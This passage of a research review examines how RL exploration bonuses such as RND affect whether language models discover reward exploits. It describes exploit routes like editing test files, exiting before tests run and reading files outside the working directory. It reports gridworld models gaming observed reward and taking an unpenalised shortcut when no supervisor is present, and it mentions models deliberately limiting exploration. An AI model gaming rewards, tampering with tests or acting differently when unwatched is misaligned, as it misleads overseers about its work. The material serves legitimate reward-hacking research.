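With RND, PPO keeps two estimates of each state's future reward, one for the task reward and one for the bonus, so the designer can treat them differently. The best setting discounted task rewards at 0.999 per step and bonuses at 0.99, so the agent looked roughly 1,000 steps ahead for task reward and 100 for novelty. Looking further ahead for novelty made the results worse. Burda and colleagues expected separate estimates to help even when both rewards were treated the same way, but they found no benefit in that case.

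At "game over", the estimate of future task reward stops, as usual, but the estimate of future bonuses continues into the next game. Suppose the agent can expect future bonuses worth 5 if it plays safe, while a difficult jump leads to a room worth 8 half the time and kills the agent otherwise. If death ends everything, the jump is worth 4 and the agent avoids it. If the agent can still expect bonuses worth 4 in the next game, the jump is worth 6, so the agent tries it. The second calculation is more accurate because the predictor keeps its training from one game to the next and the agent does get to explore again.

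Applying the same rule to the task reward would create an exploit. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent could collect a reward near the start of the game, die on purpose, and repeat this forever.

### A small example

A toy version with one output shows how the bonus falls. Each observation is a pair of numbers. State A is (1, 0), state B is (0, 1), and state C is (0.8, 0.6), which resembles A more than B does. The target multiplies both numbers by 2 and adds the results, so it outputs 2 for A, 2 for B and 2.8 for C. The predictor has the same form, but its multipliers start at zero. The agent visits only A, and each visit halves the predictor's error there.

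| Visits to A | Bonus at A | Bonus at B | Bonus at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 7.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Very many | 0 | 4 | 1.44 |

The bonus at A disappears, and the bonus at B doesn't change because training on A teaches the predictor nothing about B. The agent has never visited C either, yet C loses 82% of its bonus because it looks like A. Without this kind of generalisation, RND would have the same problem as exact counts. But it also means that an untried exploit gets only a small bonus if it resembles ordinary work.

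Burda and colleagues tested how well random network distillation detects novelty in images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, mixed in varying numbers of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose.

### Results on Montezuma's Revenge and other games

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. RND scored 8,152 on average, above the human average of 4,753. PPO without a bonus scored 2,497, and the same system with a next-state curiosity bonus scored only 400. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level.

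The researchers also trained agents on the bonus without any task reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in the best setting four of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. They picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. Once picking up a key was no longer new, the bonus no longer rewarded it, so their scores were not consistently high.

Scores on this game vary a lot between runs because they depend on discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room. They also depend on how many copies of the game the agent plays. With 1,024 copies instead of 128, a version of the agent with memory averaged 10,070.

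Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested whether bonuses help in general. They tried several bonuses with the same learning system, Rainbow, and trained it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one. The table shows both groups' results for the six games that Burda and colleagues used. Scores are comparable only within each pair of columns, because the two studies used different learning systems and amounts of training.

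| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Rainbow, ε-greedy | Rainbow with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

Both studies found a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge, but only one found gains on Venture and Private Eye. On those two games, PPO failed almost completely without a bonus, while Rainbow did well with only occasional random actions for exploration. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. On Chopper Command, for example, RND cut Rainbow's score from 12,578 to 2,675. Bonuses that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the full set of games.

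Ali Taïga and colleagues reached the same conclusion after retuning two of the bonuses on five easier games, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of researchers having tuned the bonuses to that single game. A more serious objection is that they didn't test the full RND method. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, they acknowledge using only RND's bonus formula and leaving out other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical. Their results therefore show how much the bonus adds by itself, and may understate how well the full method works.

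Their explanation for the small gains is that Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts, so it can learn many times from one rare event. PPO and GRPO learn from recent rollouts and then discard them. If this explanation is right, a bonus that brings the learner back to a rare event, such as a reward exploit, helps PPO or GRPO more than it helps Rainbow.

Even on Montezuma's Revenge, RND's best game, its agents rarely saved keys for later doors. The first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, and so pass up rewards for opening doors that are easier to reach. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time. For the same reason,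 RND would probably miss an exploit that requires the model to give up easy reward early in an attempt.

### Initialisation and the fading signal

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) identify two serious drawbacks of RND in *Self-supervised network distillation*. RND depends on a good random initialisation of the target network, and its bonus disappears as the predictor learns.

To illustrate the first with the toy example, suppose the target multiplies the second number by −2 instead of 2. States A and B still start with a bonus of 4, but the target's output for C is only 0.4, so C starts with a bonus of 0.16. By chance, C's bonus is almost as low as a familiar state's, even though the agent has never visited it. Real targets have many outputs, so an accident this large is unlikely for any one state, but random features can still do a poor job of separating the states that matter. Pecháč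 and colleagues report that RND detects large changes in the state but barely detects small ones.

The bonus is partly meant to fade so that the task reward eventually determines what the agent does, much as when a researcher tapers a shaping bonus to zero. But how quickly it fades depends on how fast the predictor learns, not on whether the agent has found anything. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that in their longer runs, which lasted a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or even fell. They suggest that the bonus may collapse at that point, leaving the agent with little incentive to explore.

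A researcher looking for an exploit can partly control how quickly the novelty bonus fades. Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on only a quarter of the observations when they used 128 copies of the game, and on a still smaller share with more copies, so that the extra data wouldn't make the bonus fade faster. Training the predictor more slowly gives the learner more time to act on each discovery. Like a shaping bonus, the novelty bonus only has to last until the learner earns the task reward from the exploit often enough to keep using it.

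Pecháč and colleagues address this problem by training the target as well. Their methods push its outputs for different states further apart, which makes small differences easier to detect. This also makes the target harder to predict, so the bonus fades more slowly. They report that their agents completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. However, training the target removes one of RND's attractions, because the designer now has to choose how to train it.

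### When novelty leads to an exploit

A novelty bonus can help a learner find an exploit only if the route to it looks new to the network that computes the bonus. That depends heavily on the network's input. If the input is only the test results, a program that solves the task and one that exploits the tests look identical, so the learner gets no bonus for trying the exploit. If the input is the whole program, a one-line change that defeats the tests may be too small to earn one.

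The route to the exploit also has to seem newer than most of the learner's other options. In the earlier example, the exploit takes three moves, each with a 1% chance. If each move is one of 100 equally likely options, there are a million possible sequences. If only five options at each stage lead anywhere new, a learner that always went somewhere new would have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences to try. If all 100 options look new, it would still have a million. The bonus helps by steering the learner away from familiar states, but it doesn't distinguish new dead ends from new opportunities.

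This explains why bonuses did well on Montezuma's Revenge. The game has a limited number of rooms, most actions leave the agent in the room it is already in, and reaching new rooms requires the same keys that earn points. A coding environment offers a practically unlimited supply of unfamiliar programs and error messages, nearly all of them worthless. (How to compute a bonus on text at all is a separate problem.)

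Some exploits fit these conditions better than others. Reading files outside the working directory could lead to one new discovery after another, so a bonus might keep the model exploring in that direction. Exiting before the tests run produces one new outcome and then ends the attempt. The bonus may lead the model to try exiting early, but it rewards no intermediate steps toward doing so and gives the model little reason to repeat it.

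Since the bonus doesn't favour exploits over other novelty, it is an inefficient way to produce a particular exploit. But it is attractive for stress tests because nobody has to describe the exploit in advance. As with shaping, the researcher should check that the model still uses any loophole it found once the bonus has faded. If the model finds no loopholes, that is only weak evidence that the environment is sound, because the network may have scored the route to one as familiar.

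### Danger, delay and other distortions

While it lasts, the bonus is part of the reward and can change what the agent prefers. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected all the points they knew how to get reliably, they often began to seek out danger. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor's error, and with it the bonus, stays higher there. Continuing bonuses after a game over probably contributes, since the agent loses less by dying.

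Similar behaviour in a coding model, such as repeated crashes or attempts to reach forbidden files, might only mean that those events were rare in the predictor's training data. A researcher could easily mistake the behaviour for a disposition to misbehave.

Forbes and colleagues analyse a less dramatic distortion, in which the agent puts off finishing the task. Their bonus was α/n, where n counts visits to a state within the current episode. If the agent could collect a final reward of 1 immediately, waiting t steps in a state it has visited n times pays when

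1 − γᵗ < α × [1/(n + 1) + γ/(n + 2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n + t)].

The left side is the value lost by delay, and the right side is the bonus gained by waiting. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, waiting one step loses 0.005 and gains 0.025/(n + 1), so waiting is worthwhile for the first three visits. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, waiting is never worthwhile. This bonus can't fade during training, because the counts restart with every episode.

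Their remedy is to make the bonus potential-based, so that by the shaping theorem it leaves the best policy unchanged. In potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the trainer subtracts them all. If the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, and the episode has N steps, the adjustment at the last step is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

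If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an agent earns bonuses of 0.5 and 0.3 in the first two steps of a three-step episode, the deduction at the last step is 0.813, which makes the discounted total of the bonuses and the deduction zero. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later, which is true of count-based, curiosity and RND bonuses.

A bonus that always sums to zero can still guide learning because the agent receives the bonus right away and the deduction much later, and its value estimates take time to connect the two. Forbes and colleagues also subtract the average bonus at each step. Otherwise the agent first learns to assign low value to the ends of episodes, which is unhelpful if the goal is there. In a more general version, the trainer deducts each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it.

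They tested these methods on a small grid world called DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. These are the results for γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025:

| Bonus | Training steps until the agent solved the task reliably | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
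| Deducted at the end, average not subtracted | never | 634.7 |
| Deducted after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

For the two agents that never solved the task, the length is the average at the end of training. The plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent still took over 60% longer than necessary to complete it. Deducting the bonus after ten steps removed nearly all this delay and sped up learning fivefold. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

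In a second test, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a nearby goal. With no bonus, it learned to do this in about 500 episodes. With plain RND, it needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. When the researchers used the potential-based versions and subtracted the average, the agent learned about as fast as with no bonus. They then lengthened the cliff to 50 squares, expecting exploration bonuses to be much more useful, but the agent without a bonus still did about as well as any other.

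In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried PBIM and related methods on a harder test, Montezuma's Revenge, and none of them outperformed plain RND. They propose a replacement called ADOPS, which doesn't require the bonuses to sum to zero. It uses the agent's two value estimates and corrects the bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best. They report that ADOPS outperforms RND on the game.

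That correction may make exploits harder to find. Its guarantee holds for an ideal version that knows the true values, but a real agent has only estimates. Before an exploit has ever succeeded, the agent may estimate that its first step is worth less than doing the task as intended. The correction would then reduce the bonus meant to encourage the agent to try the exploit.

PBIM also has the same problem under GRPO as other potential-based shaping. The bonuses and the deduction cancel when the trainer sums each rollout's rewards, so the bonuses don't steer the model toward unfamiliar behaviour.

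Another way to limit distortion is to leave the bonus out of the reward for the policy that pursues the task. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained Atari agents with two modes, one that seeks only task reward and one that seeks only RND novelty. The agent switches between modes during a game and learns from both. Across seven games, switching within a game gave better results than adding the bonus to the reward at every step. The final agent can then run in task mode alone, so it chooses any exploit it still uses for its estimated task reward. But this requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, as theirs could. GRPO learns mainly from the current model's own rollouts, so researchers who use it usually have to add the bonus to the reward and deal with the resulting distortion.

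## Exploration methods for language models

Novelty is even harder to measure in text than on an Atari screen. If a model has two likely tokens at each of 100 points in a response, it can write 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, so almost every long response would be new by an exact count.

Grouping similar responses can fail in the opposite way. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, then sorted the embeddings into cells and counted visits to each. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. An exploit that differs from an honest program by one line would probably share a cell with it.

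A model can also appear original by rewording a familiar solution. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) added an RND bonus when training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the model's responses to a problem rose from 0.308 to 0.342, but its average accuracy fell from 45.6% to 45.1%. Accuracy also fell slightly in the two other models tested.

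A game can produce unpredictable screens, but Yang and colleagues point out that when a language model works without tools, all the randomness comes from its own choice of tokens. The model can therefore create its own noisy television by writing gibberish. Punjwani and Goldblum gave their exploration bonus only to correct responses because a model could otherwise collect it by producing "novel garbage".

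Pretraining has the largest effect on which exploits a language model tries. A new Atari agent starts with nearly random actions, whereas a language model has already learned what a test file is and how programmers usually treat one. This makes some exploits far more likely than random typing would, and leaves others almost untried. Exploration methods for language models mostly adjust these existing tendencies.

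### Temperature, entropy and clipping

Temperature is the simplest adjustment. The trainer raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the rare one has a probability of 0.1%. Its probability rises to about 1% at T = 1.5 and falls to about 0.001% at T = 0.6.

A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a response has 500 such choices, an exploit requires the rare token at three of them, and a rare token anywhere else ruins the response. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 makes the three rare choices nearly 1,000 times more likely. But the chance of getting the other 497 right falls from 61% to 0.7%, so the exploit becomes only about 11 times more likely.

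Some training setups also exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. During training, Punjwani and Goldblum sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens, and only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 95%. In the example, the common token alone makes up that set at either temperature, so the model would never sample the rare one. An exploit that depends on the rare token would have a true frequency of zero until training on other responses raised the token's probability above 5%. Researchers looking for rare exploits should check this setting before adding a bonus.

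Lowering the temperature or penalising changes to the model can greatly reduce exploration. In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues used for their hackable coding task. The model solved 38.7% of four-number problems with a temperature of 1 and no KL penalty. Lower temperatures reduced this to 28.7% or less, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 reduced it to 17.8%.

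An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability across the possible next tokens. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over those tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Entropy often falls sharply early in reinforcement learning, so an exploit that hasn't appeared by then may become even rarer. The bonus counteracts this fall, but Dai and colleagues note that it depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whichever token the model draws. The bonus encourages variation at each step without favouring an unusual plan over a usual one.

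The upper clipping limit affects how fast a rare token can spread once it earns reward. For each token, GRPO calculates the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The update then maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A],

where A is the advantage. If A is positive, the token gains nothing further once ρ passes 1 + ε_high. The usual limit is 0.2, and DAPO-style training raises the upper one to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2.

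For a token that already has a probability of 90%, a 20% increase would go beyond 100%, so the limit never restrains it. A token at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%, or to 0.128% with the looser limit. The difference compounds if the token reaches the limit in every batch:

| Batches in which the token reaches the limit | Probability with a limit of 0.2 | Probability with a limit of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
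| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| 25 | 9.5% | 47.9% |

The token's probability rises as much in 25 batches under the looser limit as it does in 34 under the tighter one. An exploit that depends on three such tokens benefits more from the looser limit, because its probability can grow by up to 110% per batch instead of 73%.

This calculation assumes that the token appears in a rewarded rollout in every batch, but a rare exploit doesn't appear that often. Looser clipping helps an exploit spread but doesn't help produce the first example. It also matters only if the trainer makes several updates from one batch, since ρ starts at 1. Punjwani and Goldblum used the looser limit but made one update per batch, so it probably had little effect in their runs. A single large update can also exceed the limit.

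Larger groups draw more samples per problem without changing the distribution they come from. In *SimHack*, hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem. Larger groups may also make a novelty bonus more useful. In Gao and colleagues' Countdown runs, such a bonus raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with groups of two or three rollouts, 6.7 with groups of four and 8.7 with groups of five.

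### Rewarding unusual responses

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* introduces DIVER, a method that rewards a response for differing from the others in its group. The first measure of difference is based on BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. DIVER subtracts the BLEU score from 1 and averages the result over the other responses. The second measure is the fraction of a response's formulas that no other response contains. A response with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

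DIVER caps the bonus, lowers its weight during training and gives it only to correct answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and eight responses per problem, the version that used both measures did better than the alternatives:

| Training method | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the looser upper limit | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Training on the success of several attempts together | 41.5 | 55.3 |
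| A method that prevents entropy collapse | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| DIVER, both measures | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Restricting the bonus to correct answers was essential. When all responses, or only wrong ones, received the bonus, responses became extremely long because longer text earned more diversity reward. Accuracy fell badly and remained poor even when a length penalty kept responses shorter.

DIVER's bonus is meant to be potential-based, but its final potential is the diversity of the finished response, which is usually not zero. The bonus therefore doesn't cancel out under GRPO and can change which policy is best.

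Gao and colleagues made the opposite choice and rewarded only wrong answers. Their method, IMAGINE, applies RND to the complete prompt and response, using two tiny networks. An earlier design scored the text after every token, so five responses to one question gave the predictor 2,434 inputs. Most of these were short openings, so the predictor learned too little about long responses. Scoring only complete responses reduced the number of inputs to five.

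IMAGINE adds the bonus after calculating the group-relative advantage, because adding it earlier could push a correct but familiar response below the group's average and make that response less likely. Under GRPO, IMAGINE raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.5% on school mathematics problems, and from 38.7% to 47.4% on Countdown with four numbers. The Countdown averages cover five runs, with standard deviations of about 5 percentage points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

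It is unclear why rewarding wrong answers worked for IMAGINE and failed for DIVER. One likely reason is that IMAGINE's bonus shrinks as the predictor learns and the bonus's weight declines, whereas DIVER's bonus compares responses within each new group, so a model can keep earning it by writing more. Gao and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which left less room for them to grow longer. Neither team tested these explanations.

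Dai and colleagues measure novelty by how surprising a response is to the model that wrote it. Their bonus is the average of −log p over the response's tokens, capped at a fraction of the size of the response's original reward. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised GRPO's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. The gain depended on how the bonus's weight changed during training. A constant weight left the average at 48.2, a gradual linear decline raised it to 48.7, and a strong bonus followed by an abrupt cut raised it to 50.6.

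One method for PPO trains up to 16 value estimators on different samples of the same data and rewards the model for reaching text on which the estimators disagree. The average rose from 46.5 to 48.6. Under simplifying assumptions, this disagreement provably behaves like a count-based bonus.

Punjwani and Goldblum train an "explorer" with an RND bonus computed from the model's internal activations, then use its responses to help train a separate final model, the student, without the bonus. They keep the explorer's shortest correct response to each problem, after discarding any that loop or run too long. They fine-tune the student on at most 500 of these responses per round, then train it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

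One round of this method raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to 48.9%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training with the same total number of reinforcement learning updates. Spreading the updates over several explorers and rounds raised it to 51.8%. Ordinary training with four times as many updates reached only 47.3%. Adding the bonus to a single model's reward instead lowered its scores on general knowledge and instruction tests below those of the starting model.

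### How these bonuses would treat an exploit

These methods are all meant to improve honest reasoning. Their effect on hacking would depend largely on what counts as correct. If the environment has a loophole, a successful exploit counts as correct, so restricting the bonus to correct answers excludes gibberish but not exploits.

A diversity bonus would also break the tie when fifteen honest rollouts and one exploit all pass. Suppose the dissimilarity is 0.3 between any two honest solutions and 0.8 between the exploit and any honest solution. The exploit then scores 0.8 and each honest solution about 0.33. If the bonus isn't capped below these values, the exploit has an advantage of +3.87, however small the bonus's weight.

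As the exploit spreads, its diversity bonus falls. When the group is evenly split, both kinds of solution score 0.57, and once exploits are the majority, the bonus favours the honest solutions. A diversity bonus could therefore make a rare exploit common but also prevent it from taking over.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives correct responses a bonus based on how unlikely their least likely tokens are under a frozen copy of the starting model. Because that copy never changes, an exploit that was rare at the start would keep earning a larger bonus than honest solutions until no honest solutions were left in the group. The bonus could therefore sustain hacking that the environment's own reward would not.

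| Method | What it compares a response with | Which responses earn the bonus | What happens as an exploit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | Others in the same group | Correct | The bonus shrinks, then favours honest solutions |
| Gao and colleagues | Earlier responses, using RND | Wrong | A successful exploit earns no bonus |
| Dai and colleagues (GRPO version) | The current model's expectations | Any with a nonzero reward | The bonus shrinks |
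| Punjwani and Goldblum | Earlier responses, using RND | Correct, explorer only | The bonus fades |
| *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* | A frozen starting model | Correct | The bonus lasts while honest solutions remain |

Before the first success, a bonus for correct answers can help the model discover an exploit only indirectly, by keeping its responses varied. A bonus for wrong answers can encourage failed attempts that come close. With IMAGINE's initial settings, the most novel failure in a batch gets a bonus of 0.5. If all five responses in a group fail, the bonus gives that failure a positive advantage. If one of the five succeeds, each failure has an advantage of −0.5 before the bonus, which only raises it to zero. IMAGINE therefore encourages new kinds of failure mainly on problems the model can't yet solve.

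Most of these measures would also have trouble detecting a short exploit. Suppose the choices that lead to an exploit have a combined probability of one in a million. Their total surprise, −log p, is 13.8, which adds only 0.028 per token to the average over a 500-token response. The average for Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics is about 0.24, so differences in wording could easily hide the increase. A measure that uses only the most surprising tokens would be more sensitive. *ExTra* (2026) uses the distance between sentence embeddings, which avoids training a novelty network but could miss a one-line change for the same reason that counting cells did.

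*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) changes how the model samples tokens and leaves the reward unchanged. A small network predicts the model's deeper activations, and the method boosts tokens to which the model gives more probability than this prediction implies. If a researcher used this to search for exploits, hacking would receive no extra reward. However, the trainer would have to account for the altered sampling, because GRPO assumes that rollouts are sampled from the model's own probabilities.

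Separating the explorer from the student would suit a stress test, where the researcher only needs a list of loopholes and can discard the damaged explorer. But if the training environment had a loophole, the student could learn to exploit it. The filter would accept successful hacks, and because it keeps the shortest response to each problem, it might favour them over longer legitimate solutions. In Countdown-Code, even a small share of hacks in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach the model to hack.

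### When the honest solution is the one that goes unfound

Exploration can also lead a model away from an exploit. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. The prompt shows the model the grid and the available moves but not the objective. Each game has two scores, an observed reward used for training and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted.

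Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games. Before training, all models scored near the minimum. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it also earns reward for stepping on and off one arrow tile. After training, the 7B and 14B models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The smaller models got stuck in the same loop.

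In the game Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that the hidden reward always penalises but the observed reward penalises only when a supervisor is present. Two of three 7B runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, but the researchers had to stop its runs on this game before they had settled.

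Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways of getting the models to explore more:

- A prompt to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move made the models explore more at first in Absent Supervisor, but they settled on the shortcut once they found it.
- Showing the last ten steps instead of two had no lasting effect.
- An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and a weight of 0.1 made the models' output incoherent.

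Another attempt, giving credit for individual steps, made no difference. The paper concludes that the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, so they never try the safe alternative.

This explanation may overstate the role of exploration. Finding the safe policy helps only if the observed reward favours it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without training on the game and earned a hidden reward of 48.4 but an observed reward of only 24.1. The trained models earned about 22 from the loop, so GRPO would have favoured laps only slightly even if the models had discovered them. (Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum observed reward at about 50, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut is quicker and goes unpunished when the supervisor is absent, so the observed reward favours it however much the model explores.

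Island Navigation is a clearer case of too little exploration, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal, which ended the game early and avoided the penalty for each extra step. Reaching the goal earns a reward of about 45, far more than drowning, and one 14B run learned to do it. Better exploration should help, since the reward would reinforce the right behaviour as soon as the model found it.

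In coding environments too, exploration can help a model find a hidden loophole, or an honest solution that it would otherwise miss. A novelty bonus could delay hacking by raising the honest success rate, even while it makes the model's behaviour more varied.

### The missing test

A limited search found no experiment that used RND or a similar bonus to look for reward exploits in a language model. In related work, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced curiosity-driven red teaming, which rewards one language model for writing novel prompts that draw toxic responses from another. The novelty bonus helped the first model find faults in the second, not in its own training reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) has the opposite aim of reducing reward hacking when a system picks the best of several responses.

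Countdown-Code would be a good place to run the missing test. Its proxy and true rewards are both exact, and novelty bonuses already improve honest play in the game it is based on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to hack there without a warm start, so it leaves room for a bonus to make a difference. The test could compare four groups of runs:

| Group | Bonus | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Shows how often ordinary training finds the exploit |
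| 2 | RND, for responses the test rejects | Encourages new kinds of failed attempt |
| 3 | RND, for responses the test accepts | Encourages unusual ways of passing |
| 4 | The bonuses from group 2, shuffled among rejected responses | Shows whether random extra reward has the same effect |

All the runs would use the same problems and the same total number of rollouts, because runs with equal numbers of training steps would use different numbers of rollouts if their group sizes differed. Each setting would need about ten runs because the onset of hacking varies so much by chance. If hacking appeared in none of the ten runs without the bonus, it would have to appear in at least five of the ten with it for chance to be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03).

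The researcher would record when the model first tries to tamper with the test, when it first succeeds, the share of rollouts that contain a hack, and the true reward. No score would include the bonus. The first two measurements show whether the bonus helped the model discover the exploit, and the share of rollouts with a hack shows whether it helped the exploit spread.

The true reward helps explain a change in hacking. If it rises while hacking falls, the bonus has probably helped the model find honest solutions. If it falls before the first successful hack, the bonus may have damaged the model's ability to play the game. The shortage of honest solutions could then increase hacking even if the bonus hadn't made the exploit easier to find. As with shaping, training should continue for a while after the bonus ends.

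If the bonus makes no difference, the novelty measure may have missed the exploit. A model may also deliberately limit its exploration, a possibility *Exploration Hacking* studies.

To check the novelty measure, the researcher could add a version that counts simple actions instead of scoring the text. In Countdown-Code, each response changes the solution file, the test file, both or neither, so there are only four combinations. The first response to change the test file would earn a large bonus, whatever its wording. But the researcher needs some idea of where the loophole might be to decide which actions to count.
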